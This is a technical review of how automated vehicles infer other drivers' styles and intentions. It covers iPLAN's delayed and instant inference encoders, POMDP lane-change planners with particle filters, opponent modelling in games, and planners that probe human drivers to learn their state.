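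They then varied one parameter at a time for 120 of the vehicles and checked whether the fit got worse. Changing the weight on keeping to a preferred speed or the weight on gentle acceleration worsened the fit for at least 94% of drivers. But changing the weight on avoiding conflicts made no detectable difference for 71% of the drivers who had a crossing vehicle to avoid, because the recorded cars had rarely come close enough for it to matter. Changing the perception delay, the parameter closest to inattention, made no detectable difference for 50%. The data probably reveal less than these percentages suggest, because varying one parameter at a time cannot detect cases where a change in one parameter makes up for a change in another.

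The conflict weight matters a great deal when cars do come close. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 encounters in which two vehicles would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. Ordinary driving may therefore reveal less about this weight than about any other parameter, even though it matters most in an emergency. Diversity doesn't cause this problem, which would also arise if all drivers had the same unknown conflict weight.

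### A varied population and the starting guess

An observer who guesses "normal" for every scripted driver will be right 80% of the time in the mild iPLAN mix and 40% of the time in the chaotic mix. In both, the remaining drivers are split evenly between aggressive and conservative. Information theory measures this kind of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

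$$H=-\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s).$$

The uncertainty about one driver's type is 0.92 bits in the mild mix and 1.57 bits in the chaotic mix, just below the maximum of 1.58 for three types. So the starting guess is closer to an even split among the types in the more varied population.

But a flatter guess can help when the evidence points to an uncommon type. In the earlier example, a car holds its speed while closing on a slower one. Suppose 60% of aggressive drivers would do this, and 20% of other drivers would do it because they are about to overtake or are not paying attention. The motion is then three times as likely if the driver is aggressive. The table applies these assumed rates to the 50 scripted drivers in each mix.

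| | Mild | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive drivers | 5 | 15 |
| Aggressive drivers who hold their speed | 3 | 9 |
| Other drivers | 45 | 35 |
| Other drivers who hold their speed | 9 | 7 |
| Chance that a driver who holds speed is aggressive | 3 in 12, or 25% | 9 in 16, or 56% |

The same evidence raises the probability that a driver is aggressive from 10% to 25% in the mild mix and from 30% to 56% in the chaotic mix. If the ego vehicle treats a driver as aggressive once the probability passes 50%, then after one observation in chaotic traffic it would correctly identify nine of the 15 aggressive drivers and misclassify seven others. In mild traffic, it would miss all five aggressive drivers. A varied population can therefore make aggressive drivers quicker to recognise.

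In the mild mix, this observation increases the uncertainty about the driver's type from 0.92 to 1.19 bits, because it conflicts with the expectation that nearly everyone is normal. In the chaotic mix, it reduces the uncertainty from 1.57 to 1.42 bits. Averaged over drivers who hold their speed and drivers who do not, one observation removes about 0.05 bits in the mild mix and 0.11 bits in the chaotic mix. This difference is much smaller than the 0.65 bits of extra uncertainty that the chaotic mix starts with, so types remain harder to guess there on average.

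All of this assumes the observer's prior matches the traffic. An ego vehicle that expects the mild mix but drives in the chaotic one would estimate the probability at 25% instead of 56%. Jain and colleagues provide evidence from another simulation that a good prior matters. In it, an automated car approached an intersection where an oncoming driver might go straight or turn left across its path. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than the minimum distance between them in runs where the automated car knew the other driver's intention.

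In the runs where the other driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 17.83% when the automated car used only the prior, and 17.05% when it used only the value that best fitted the observed motion. The rate fell to 0.78% when the car combined the two and used the most probable value. There were no collisions when it planned for the whole range of possibilities. So most of the benefit came from combining a good prior with observation, rather than from planning for more than one possibility.

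### Mistakes about several neighbours

The more cars a vehicle has to judge, the more likely it is to misjudge at least one. A vehicle about to change lanes has to consider at least the car ahead and the two cars it would move between. If it assumes each is the most common type, it will be right about all three 51% of the time in the mild mix (0.8³) but only 6% in the chaotic mix (0.4³).

The calculation overstates the danger because many mistakes are harmless. A normal driver and a conservative one have the same range of desired speeds in iPLAN, so confusing them will seldom change what the ego vehicle should do. Although a learner observes up to 15 vehicles, most are too far away to affect its next action.

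It also treats the neighbours as independent, but drivers react to each other. The closing car is more likely to overtake if the next driver in the other lane leaves room, so misjudging that driver can lead to a wrong prediction about the lane change. The ego vehicle can also use these reactions to infer what it cannot see. A car that brakes early is some evidence that a hidden car ahead of it is slowing down.

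Khakpour and colleagues measured how much these links matter by comparing their model with a version in which each driver expects the others to continue without reacting. Accounting for anticipation among drivers improved accuracy modestly. It reduced the average position error by 0.47 m, from 8.09 to 7.62 m, for vehicles that had another car to interact with, but by only 0.07 m for vehicles without one.

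In iPLAN, the network that estimates a neighbour's driving style processes each neighbour separately. Wu and colleagues define its input as that neighbour's own past positions and speeds and the previous style estimate. The input does not include the neighbour's gap to the car in front, even though a preference for short gaps helps distinguish aggressive drivers.

### When variety helps or does not matter

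"Varied" can mean that driver types are evenly mixed or that they are far apart. An even mix makes the starting guess less certain, but a wide separation makes each observation more informative. Suppose that two types are equally common and that an observer can measure a driver's preferred time gap with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 s. iPLAN's normal and aggressive drivers prefer gaps of 1.5 and 1.2 s, so a guess based on one measurement would be wrong 38% of the time. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's timid and aggressive drivers prefer 2.0 and 1.0 s, so the guess would be wrong 16% of the time.

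This does not help with the comparison between mild and chaotic traffic, because iPLAN uses the same three types in both and changes only their shares. But it means a result from that comparison may not apply to populations that are more varied in the other sense.

A more basic objection is that good driving may not require knowing the other driver's type. When one action is good enough under every likely explanation of a driver's motion, there is little to gain from working out which explanation is right. For example, if the ego vehicle in the next lane slows slightly, it will have room whether the closing driver follows, overtakes or brakes at the last moment.

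*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested how much accurate predictions help a planner by connecting several prediction models to two planners and running them on scenarios from real driving logs. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full versions or better. Driving performance also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next. One of the planners prepares a separate plan for each likely future but makes all the plans start the same way, so the car can delay choosing between them. The other road users replayed their recorded motion and did not react to the automated car, so these tests could not show whether better predictions help when drivers respond to each other.

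There is also evidence that learning agents model others mainly when they can use the model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to cook soup with partners who differed in how fast they could do two tasks. Nobody told the agents to estimate these speeds, but the researchers could still read them from an agent's memory, and the readings became more accurate as an episode went on. The readings were much less accurate for agents that had no control over which task their partner did.

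The result may not apply directly to highway driving, because a learner there cannot give orders to neighbouring drivers, and they do not share its reward. But it suggests that a learner with a memory might pick up what it needs to know about driving styles without a separate module for estimating them.

### From modelling opponents to modelling drivers

Researchers studied this kind of inference in games long before they applied it to learning vehicles. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, traces the idea of reasoning about a player's hidden type to game theory in the 1960s. The observer starts with a list of possible types and updates their probabilities as the other player acts. According to the survey, a few observations are often enough if the true type or a similar one is on the list.

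Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy*, tested this in 78 simple two-player games with ten possible types. Their program often identified the other player's true type within three to five rounds. The prior could still affect the program's long-term payoffs, because it influenced the opening moves and the other player adapted to them. Similarly, an ego vehicle that brakes because of a wrong first guess may lose a gap it cannot get back.

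With neural networks, agents no longer needed a list of types. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) added a network that summarises an opponent's past behaviour and passes the summary to the part of the agent that chooses actions. They tested it in a small simulated soccer game against an opponent that played either offensively or defensively. Against the offensive opponent, an agent trained only on that opponent earned an average reward of 0.897. Of the agents trained against both, the ordinary one earned 0.811 and the two with an opponent network earned 0.875 and 0.870. These three agents all earned about 0.49 against the defensive opponent.

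He and colleagues also trained the network with labels for the type of opponent it was facing. The average reward rose slightly in one version, from 0.660 to 0.669, and did not improve in the other. This supports the view that an agent can adapt to different opponents without learning researchers' labels for them.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) came closer to separating style from intention. Their observer model took in the movements of other agents around a grid. One network summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes as its "character", and another summarised the current episode as its "mental state". A third network used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. When the agents' behaviour depended on both their character and their current situation, the predictions were best with both summaries.

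One of Rabinowitz and colleagues' tests closely resembles the case of the closing car. Most agents would travel some distance for a favourite object, but 20% had such a high penalty for moving that they generally took the nearest one. When an agent made a long trip to an object, the observer confidently predicted that it would seek the same object again. The observer was more cautious when an agent took the nearest object, because that object could be its favourite or just the closest. In another test, an observer trained on one population predicted less well in others. After training on a mixture of two populations, it learned to work out which one an agent came from.

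That observer could see the whole grid and usually had past episodes to study, whereas a vehicle on a highway sees only what is nearby and mostly encounters vehicles it has not observed before. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) addresses the limited view with a method called LIAM. During training, a network learns to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from only the learner's own. After training, the learner no longer needs the other agents' data. In each episode, its estimate starts as roughly an average over the possible agents and becomes more specific as it observes more.

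The same learning algorithm generally earned more reward with LIAM than without it, and sometimes about as much as a version with direct access to the other agents' observations and actions. But Papoudakis and colleagues assumed that the other agents follow one of a fixed set of policies, all equally likely at the start. iPLAN has a similar design and also starts from a neutral estimate, but its network learns by predicting where a neighbour will go rather than by reconstructing what the neighbour sees, so it does not need access to other vehicles' data even in training.

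### Inferring drivers' objectives from data

Researchers have recently tried to infer what drivers want, such as a destination or a preferred speed, instead of an abstract summary of their behaviour. These preferences are easier to interpret, and a planner can use them to predict how a driver would act in a new situation. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) studies a very small version of the problem, in which two players each choose whether to go or wait. It compares three ways of inferring their preferences, first in an abstract game and then at a simulated intersection without traffic lights.

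Almost all the models of driver traits that Brown and colleagues reviewed in 2020 return a single best estimate. Such an estimate doesn't show whether a driver's desired speed is clear or is uncertain because the driver is stuck behind a truck. Jain and colleagues instead generate 1,000 samples of what the other driver might want, which takes about 7 milliseconds. Their method can also use camera images. In one test, the colour of the oncoming car indicated whether it would turn, much as an indicator light would. This cue, which a learner in Highway-Env doesn't have, let the automated car recognise the intention before it had seen the other car move.

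Recovering objectives does not remove the ambiguity, because different assumptions about drivers can fit the same recordings. Khakpour and colleagues fitted three versions of their model, in which drivers were self-interested and anticipated each other, ignored how others would react, or sought the best total outcome for everyone. On the recordings used for fitting, the average errors were 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 m respectively, so they barely differed between selfish and cooperative drivers. The differences became clear only when the models predicted vehicles not used in the fitting. With only the route known, the self-interested version had an error of 7.45 m, about 0.3 m less than either of the others.

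In the same study, Khakpour and colleagues tested two ways of choosing parameters for an unfamiliar vehicle. They used either the average for drivers making the same kind of manoeuvre or the complete set from one such driver chosen at random, which keeps correlated traits together. The average predicted speed and acceleration better, while the differences in position error were too small to be conclusive. But when every simulated vehicle received the average parameters and only the routes were known, the vehicles' mean speeds showed only 81% of the variation in the recordings, compared with 92% when drivers were chosen at random. The researchers therefore recommend the average for predicting a particular vehicle and random draws for creating realistic traffic.

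## What knowing a driver's style is worth

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) tested how much knowing other drivers' styles helps an automated car change lanes on a simulated freeway. Sunberg and Kochenderfer extended the experiment in 2020. Both studies compare a planner that is given every driver's true IDM and MOBIL parameters with one that treats all drivers alike. The difference in performance is roughly the most that any estimate of style could add on this task. The iPLAN experiments have no such comparison, so they cannot show how much room for improvement remains.

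### The task and the planners

In the 2020 version, the ego vehicle starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and has 1,000 m to reach the leftmost, with up to 10 cars around it. Covering that distance at 30 m/s takes 33 seconds, and a single lane change takes 1.5 seconds, so the hard part is finding gaps. A run counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s. Crashes cannot happen in the simulation because the scripted drivers always brake in time and the planner is not allowed to choose an action that would cause a collision.

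Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the other drivers' parameters. The car keeps a probability distribution over these parameters, called a belief, updates it after each observation, and chooses actions that do well given that belief. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so each planner simulates 1,000 possible futures before every decision, up to 30 seconds ahead, and concentrates on the actions that look most promising. The planners differ in what they assume about the other drivers.

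| Planner | Assumption about the other drivers |
|---|---|
| Assume normal | Everyone has the "normal" parameters |
| Naive MDP | Everyone gets new random parameters at every step |
| Mean state | Each driver's parameters equal the average of the current belief |
| QMDP | Each driver's parameters are uncertain now but will be known after one step |
| POMCPOW | Each driver's parameters are uncertain, and later observations will narrow them down |
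| Fully informed | The true parameters are known |

The mean-state, QMDP and POMCPOW planners get their beliefs from a particle filter. For each neighbouring car, the filter keeps up to 5,000 "particles", each of which is a complete guess at the driver's parameters. Every 0.75 seconds it uses each guess to predict the car's speed and lane, and compares the prediction with what the car did. A guess that predicted speed $\hat v$ when the car drove at $v$ gets a weight proportional to

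$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{2\,|v-\hat v|}{a}\right),$$

where $a$ sets the size of the random variation in acceleration. With $a = 1.4$, an error of 0.35 m/s halves the weight and an error of 0.7 m/s removes the guess altogether. Predicting the wrong lane cuts the weight by 95%. The filter then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

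An invented example shows why it matters how a planner uses its belief. Suppose the ego vehicle needs one more lane change, and the only gap now is in front of a driver who is equally likely to make room or to brake hard at the last moment. Reaching the lane adds 1 to the score, and causing hard braking subtracts 4. Moving in behind the driver is safe, but half the time the ego vehicle will run out of road first, so this option has an expected score of 0.5.

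The mean-state planner assumes a driver halfway between the two possibilities, who brakes gently enough to stay within the limit, so it takes the gap. The true expected value of doing so is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1. QMDP considers both kinds of driver and does not take the gap. However, it assumes that the driver's type will be known after one more step, whatever it does, so it values waiting at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the driver keeps cruising, waiting reveals nothing and the road runs out. POMCPOW can account for the fact that waiting would reveal nothing, and it may choose an action that makes the driver react. The other two planners would never accept a lower reward to gain information, because they plan as if the driver's type were already known or would be revealed at the next step regardless of what they did.

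*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) reports the same ranking in a small example outside driving. An agent that had to get past another agent of unknown type reached its goal in five steps with full POMDP planning, six with QMDP, and seven when it planned as if there were no uncertainty.

### Half the delay or half the hard braking

The 2017 study had no distance limit and measured the average time to reach the left lane and the number of hard brakes along the way. When drivers' traits were independent of each other and the planners were allowed an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the fully informed planner, which knew the other drivers' parameters, arrived 9.0 seconds sooner than the one that assumed normal drivers, a 50% reduction. When both planners had to reach the lane in an average of 10 seconds, the fully informed one caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes per run, also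 a 50% reduction.

In the 2020 study, assuming that every driver is normal makes a simple planner overconfident. It usually reaches the left lane but causes many unsafe situations on the way, because some of the drivers it cuts in front of are not normal.

The naive MDP planner is too cautious and reaches the goal in at most 80% of runs, however little weight it puts on safety. It uses the right range of driving styles but assumes that each driver's style changes at random at every step. If styles are fixed, a driver has a 10% chance of being in the most aggressive tenth. If style changes at random every 0.75 seconds, the chance that the driver will be that aggressive at least once in the next six seconds is 57%. The planner therefore treats nearly every gap as dangerous, and it doesn't lower its estimate of the risk from a driver who has been considerate for half a minute.

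The planners that estimate each driver's style generally do better. Mean state is still overconfident, QMDP is usually safer, and POMCPOW matches or beats both. Relative to the two simple planners, POMCPOW typically either halves the rate of unsafe situations or raises the success rate by 50%, depending on the weight given to safety.

### When one trait reveals the others

An observer can recover much more of the fully informed planner's advantage when drivers' traits are correlated. Sunberg and colleagues found that when a single number set all of a driver's parameters, even a planner that used only the most likely estimate of each driver's traits matched the fully informed planner. When the traits were independent, the same planner barely beat the one that assumed normal drivers, while POMCP, a predecessor of POMCPOW, closed about half the gap between that baseline and the fully informed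 planner. The 2020 study found the same pattern with a larger set of planners. With fully correlated traits, mean state, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the fully informed planner. With independent traits, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, QMDP clearly beat mean state, and all three fell significantly short of the fully informed planner.

This is because some traits are much easier to observe than others. The simulated drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, so the filter soon estimates that speed well. The traits that determine how a driver will respond to the ego vehicle, such as politeness and preferred time gap, hardly affect a car's motion when nothing is obstructing it. Desired speed is enough for planning a lane change only if it reliably indicates those traits, for example if fast drivers are always impolite. Otherwise, the filter provides a good deal of information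 about the driver, but not the information needed for a lane change.

In the 2017 study, planners could recover most of the loss even when driver traits were only partly correlated, at 0.75. At that correlation, knowing a driver's desired speed exactly would reduce the uncertainty (standard deviation) about the desired time gap only from 0.29 s to about 0.20 s. A lane change evidently does not require a precise estimate of every trait.

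It is unclear how strongly drivers' traits are correlated in real traffic. *NOVA* finds that one measure of aggressiveness accounts for nearly all the variance between drivers, which favours simple estimation. But IDM parameters fitted to individual drivers on a Californian freeway show no correlation stronger than 0.25, and almost none (0.04) between desired speed and time gap. Fitting errors weaken such correlations, and rush-hour recordings contain little evidence about desired speeds, so the true correlations are probably stronger. If they are still near these values, however, real drivers are closer to the difficult case.

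A planner does not need to know exactly how strongly drivers' traits are correlated. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave QMDP and POMCPOW the wrong assumption about this correlation, performance did not fall abruptly. The mean-state planner drove better when its filter estimated a single "aggressiveness" for each car, even in populations where the traits were independent. A crude estimate of a driver can be more useful than a detailed one if the details are mostly noise.

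### Expecting too little variety

A wrong assumption about the range of drivers is more serious. Sunberg and Kochenderfer kept the planners' assumptions fixed and multiplied the true spread of every parameter by a factor between 0.2 and 2. At a factor of 2, for example, desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 s, while the planners' assumed range stayed at 1.0 to 2.0 s.

The planners' success fell considerably, both in absolute terms and relative to the fully informed planner, when real drivers varied more than the planners assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. This is probably because a particle filter can discard guesses that don't fit but has few or no guesses outside its starting range. If that range begins at 1.0 s, a driver who follows at 0.6 s will look like one who prefers 1.0 s, however long the car watches. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend assuming a wider range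 of drivers than one expects.

This experiment is also fairly direct evidence that variety makes driving harder. All the planners succeeded more often in the narrower populations, even though their assumptions were wrong there. But in the wider populations, drivers varied more and the planners' assumptions were also less accurate, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline in success came from each.

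### The limits of the simulated drivers

These results come from nearly ideal conditions for inference. The simulated drivers follow the same formulas the filter assumes, and the ego vehicle measures every position and speed exactly. Each driver's parameters also stay fixed throughout a run, whereas Chen and colleagues found that people's fitted time gaps vary mostly from one episode to the next. Knowing a real driver's parameters from a minute ago would therefore help much less than in Sunberg's experiments.

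The drivers also have no changing intentions, such as a plan to leave at the next exit. Sunberg and Kochenderfer expect planning around intentions to be even more valuable than planning around style, but they did not test this. Because crashes are impossible, the studies measure the value of knowing a driver's style in time and hard braking, and these results cannot be converted into the collision-based success rate that iPLAN uses.

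Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, tried particle filtering on recordings of real traffic. They estimated each driver's desired speed and randomness, fixed the other IDM parameters, and simulated 20 cars at a time for five seconds. The table gives the typical position error at the end, averaged over 15 scenes from each set of recordings.

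| Method | US Highway 101 | German highways |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with default parameters | 27.8 m | 18.3 m |
| IDM with one fitted set for everyone | 7.3 m | 35.1 m |
| IDM with filtered individual parameters | 5.9 m | 8.0 m |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m |

On Highway 101, most of the improvement over the default came from using parameters that suited the road. The default desired speed was 30 m/s, while the fitted one was about 18 m/s. Estimating each driver's parameters separately reduced the error by only another 1.4 m. On the German highways, the individual estimates were much worse than assuming that every car would keep its speed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this may be because they did not estimate the preferred gaps. However, the constant-speed assumption produced many collisions on Highway 101, while the IDM produced none.

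The filter seems to have made its estimates from the same five seconds of traffic that the simulation then reproduced. If so, predicting what a driver will do next would be harder than these figures suggest. Filtering was also too slow to use on the road at the time, because it took 30 seconds to process five seconds of traffic.

### Testing a driver on purpose

If politeness does not show while a driver is cruising, the ego vehicle can do something that makes it show. People do this when they drift toward the next lane to see whether anyone makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that chooses such actions itself. At each step its reward is

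$$H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of its belief about the driver, measured as entropy, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the ordinary reward for driving well and avoiding collisions. The planner predicts how each type of driver would respond to a manoeuvre and favours manoeuvres to which the types would respond differently.

Sadigh and colleagues had a car use probing to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. Its probes, which nobody had specifically programmed, included nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove with the car in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched, and watching alone sometimes led to the wrong answer. When the car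 concluded that a driver was distracted, it backed off, for example by returning to its own lane.

Better estimates do not necessarily lead to better driving, and Sadigh and colleagues do not claim that they do. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that active probing performed better overall than passive learning in simulated driving. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway task, however, the ability to plan tests that sacrifice some immediate reward mattered little. POMCPOW, which has this ability, outperformed QMDP, which lacks it, in only some cases. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the car being able to reach its goal without such tests. The car also could not reverse a lane change once it had begun, which probably left little room for tentative moves.

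Probing can also change the other driver's behavior. Sadigh and colleagues assume a fixed driving style but note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive after being probed. They did not examine whether people would accept being probed. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the automated car makes small probes within a risk limit, and the other driver yields because they take the probes as a sign that the car is committed to going first. This resolves the conflict but makes the driver's style harder to infer, because someone who yields to a pushy car may not be timid in general.

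When a driver and an automated car meet repeatedly, each can infer the other's style. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a driver who repeatedly meets the same automated car as it tries to change lanes, and who gradually forms a view of whether it is assertive or defensive. If the car always gives way, people may learn to take advantage of it, so its planner has to account for what its behaviour reveals about its style. This matters less on a highway where most drivers meet only once, unless people come to recognise a make of automated car and expect all cars of that make to behave alike.

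### Drivers who make mistakes

Even a perfect estimate of a driver's style would not make predictions perfect, because people look only a short way ahead and do not always choose the action that suits them best. Economists call this bounded rationality. *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) analyses mathematically how much it reduces the performance of an automated car that plans around one such driver.

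Their analysis starts from how prediction errors add up. Suppose each predicted action is off by an average of $\mu$, with random variation of standard deviation $\sigma$. In the simplest case, the predicted state after $l$ steps is off by $l\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{l}\,\sigma$, so the systematic error grows faster than the random error. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the random error is larger after one step, but after 25 steps the systematic error is 5 and the random error is 2.5. A wrong belief about a driver's style causes systematic error because it skews every prediction the same way, while errors from momentary lapses partly cancel out. Knowing a driver's style therefore matters more the further ahead a car plans.

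For a car that plans $L$ steps ahead, Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reward it loses compared with ideal planning:

$$\gamma^{L}\mu_v+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(V_{\max}+l\,R_{\max})\,\gamma^{l}\sqrt{E(l)}.$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the average error in the car's estimate of what happens beyond its planning horizon, $E(l)$ measures the accumulated prediction error, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest possible long-run and single-step rewards. Planning further ahead shrinks the first term because the car relies less on its rough estimate of the distant future, but it also adds terms to the sum because the car relies more on its predictions of the driver. Wang and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon helps up to a point and then hurts, and that better predictions of the driver help far more than a better estimate of the distant future.

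The reasoning is sensible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The graphs mostly plot the formula for chosen parameter values rather than results from simulated traffic. In the first setting listed for the effect of the horizon, going from one step to two reduces the first term by about 1.3 but adds about 26 to the sum, so the limit gets worse immediately. The limit on the car's loss is also very loose. Halving the average prediction error lowers it from about 4,000 to 1,800, but with the default settings the car's value function cannot exceed 10, so its loss could never come close to either figure.

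## Instant and delayed inference

A car that has just come into view may change lanes within seconds, long before its driver's habits are clear. iPLAN therefore keeps two estimates for every neighbour. The instant inference covers the driver's response to the traffic at that moment and relies mainly on the current observation. The delayed inference covers driving style and builds up from a history of observations. They correspond to the instant and behavioral incentives that Wu and colleagues give each driver.

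Delayed inference takes time because a few seconds of motion fit several driving styles. A driver's preferred gap, for example, would take time to infer even if every observation were up to date and every driver reacted at once. This delay is separate from sensor delay and reaction time. With a sensor delay, a vehicle receives outdated positions, so a car travelling at 37.5 m/s appears 7.5 m behind its true position if the delay is 0.2 seconds. Reaction time is the lag between an event, such as the car ahead braking, and a driver's response.

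### Estimating style by predicting motion

At each step, an iPLAN learner passes a neighbour's last 10 observed states (position and velocity) and the previous estimate of that neighbour's style to an encoder. The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, so the order of events can affect the result. It outputs eight numbers as the proposed new style estimate. These numbers have no assigned meanings, and the training data contain no labels such as "aggressive".

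The encoder learns through prediction. A second recurrent network, the decoder, takes the same history together with the style estimate and predicts the neighbour's next 10 states. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{10N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|D(h_j^{t},\hat\beta_j^{t})-h_j^{t+10}\right\|_1 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of vehicles, $h_j^{t}$ is the last 10 states of vehicle $j$, $h_j^{t+10}$ is its next 10 states, $\hat\beta_j^{t}$ is the style estimate and $D$ is the decoder. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute errors.

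A network can learn about driving style by predicting where cars will go. For example, suppose a normal and a conservative iPLAN driver are both travelling at 20 m/s, want to reach 24 m/s, and have a clear road ahead. Under the IDM, the normal driver will have travelled about 2.5 m further than the conservative one after five seconds and 4 m further after ten. A network that can tell the two apart will make smaller prediction errors, especially over the longer horizon.

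However, some traits affect the loss much more than others. If two normal drivers start at 20 m/s and one wants to reach 24 m/s and the other 25, they will be 7 m apart after ten seconds. Desired speed therefore affects the prediction more than whether a driver accelerates normally or conservatively. Politeness barely affects the average error, so iPLAN is likely to share the weakness of Sunberg and colleagues' particle filters, which estimated desired speed much better than politeness.

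The decoder also receives the 10-step history directly, so it could make good predictions while making little use of the eight numbers. One could check whether those numbers describe driving style by trying to predict each driver's true type from them, much as Mon-Williams and colleagues read partners' speeds from an agent's memory. Wu and colleagues instead judge the estimates by their effect on driving.

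They also tried other versions of the style module. One took the whole history as a flat list, without a recurrent network, and generally earned less reward. Another used the square root of the summed squared errors in both of iPLAN's prediction losses, which gives large errors more weight. In chaotic traffic, its average reward was 48.2, against 53.3 for the standard version. This is weak evidence for the standard loss, because the comparison used one training run of each version and 32 test episodes, and the difference is about 1.9 times its standard error.

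### The instant estimate and its memory

The style encoder handles each neighbour separately, but the instant encoder considers all the observed vehicles together. It begins with a graph attention network, which treats every vehicle as a point in a network and combines information from the others. In simplified form, the new description of vehicle $j$ is

$$x'_j=\sum_k \alpha_{jk}Wx_k,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_{jk}=1,$$

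where $x_k$ contains vehicle $k$'s observed state and estimated style, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\alpha_{jk}$ is the weight given to vehicle $k$ when describing vehicle $j$. The network computes these weights from the vehicles' features. A car directly ahead of $j$ might get a high weight, and one three lanes away a low weight.

The result and the previous instant estimate go to a recurrent network. According to the workshop version of Wu and colleagues' paper, the attention network extracts the spatial relations among vehicles, and the recurrent network extracts information from the history of their interactions.

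A decoder then predicts where the neighbours will be over the next five steps. It predicts one step, uses that prediction as the input for the next, and repeats, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. With $\hat o_j^{t+k}$ for the predicted state of vehicle $j$ after $k$ steps and $o_j^{t+k}$ for the actual state, the loss is

$$J_\zeta=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left\|\hat o_j^{t+k}-o_j^{t+k}\right\|_1 .$$

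Despite its name, the instant estimate also depends on earlier steps. Its recurrent network starts from the previous instant estimate, and its input includes the style estimate, which depends on at least the last 10 steps. Some memory is necessary because a single observation does not show acceleration or braking.

| | Style estimate (delayed) | Instant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | One neighbour's last 10 states | Current states of all observed vehicles |
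| Other input | Previous style estimate | Style estimates and previous instant estimate |
| Encoder | Recurrent network | Graph attention network, then recurrent network |
| Prediction used in training | Next 10 states | Next 5 states |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

Because of this division, only the instant encoder can take into account the gap between a driver and the car in front. Wu and colleagues also tried adding an attention network to the style module, but this reduced the reward and slowed the program down. They tested this in Non-Cooperative Navigation, a simpler environment in which agents try to reach landmarks without colliding. Agents don't follow one another there, so the result is weak evidence of whether the style encoder would benefit from information about gaps on a highway.

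### Using both estimates to choose an action

A learner goes through the same sequence at every step. It observes the vehicles around it, updates the style estimates, uses these to update the instant estimates, and then picks an action $a^t$ from its policy:

$$a^t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid o^t,\hat\beta^t,\hat\zeta^t).$$

The policy receives the current observation $o^t$ as well as the style estimates $\hat\beta^t$ and the instant estimates $\hat\zeta^t$, so it does not have to rely on either kind of estimate. If a car's speed alone shows that it is dangerous, the policy can respond to the speed directly.

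Rewards train the policy and its critic, while the two prediction losses train the encoders and decoders. The encoders therefore learn whatever helps predict motion, whether or not it helps the learner drive. The advantage is that every observed movement provides training data, even in episodes where little of interest happens to the learner. The disadvantage is that the encoders get no direct signal when the policy crashes because it lacked some information.

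The meaning of the policy's inputs also shifts as the encoders learn, which may be why a low learning rate suits the instant encoder. When Wu and colleagues raised its rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001, the learners earned less reward in mild traffic. The instant module therefore learns more slowly than the style module in training, although it reacts faster within an episode.

### How fast the style estimate settles

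iPLAN does not adopt the style encoder's proposal outright. It moves the old estimate only part of the way:

$$\hat\beta^{t}=\eta\,E(h^{t},\hat\beta^{t-1})+(1-\eta)\,\hat\beta^{t-1},$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues call this a soft update. All eight numbers start at zero, which serves as a neutral guess. The purpose of the soft update is to avoid abrupt changes in the estimates and so keep the learner's behaviour stable.

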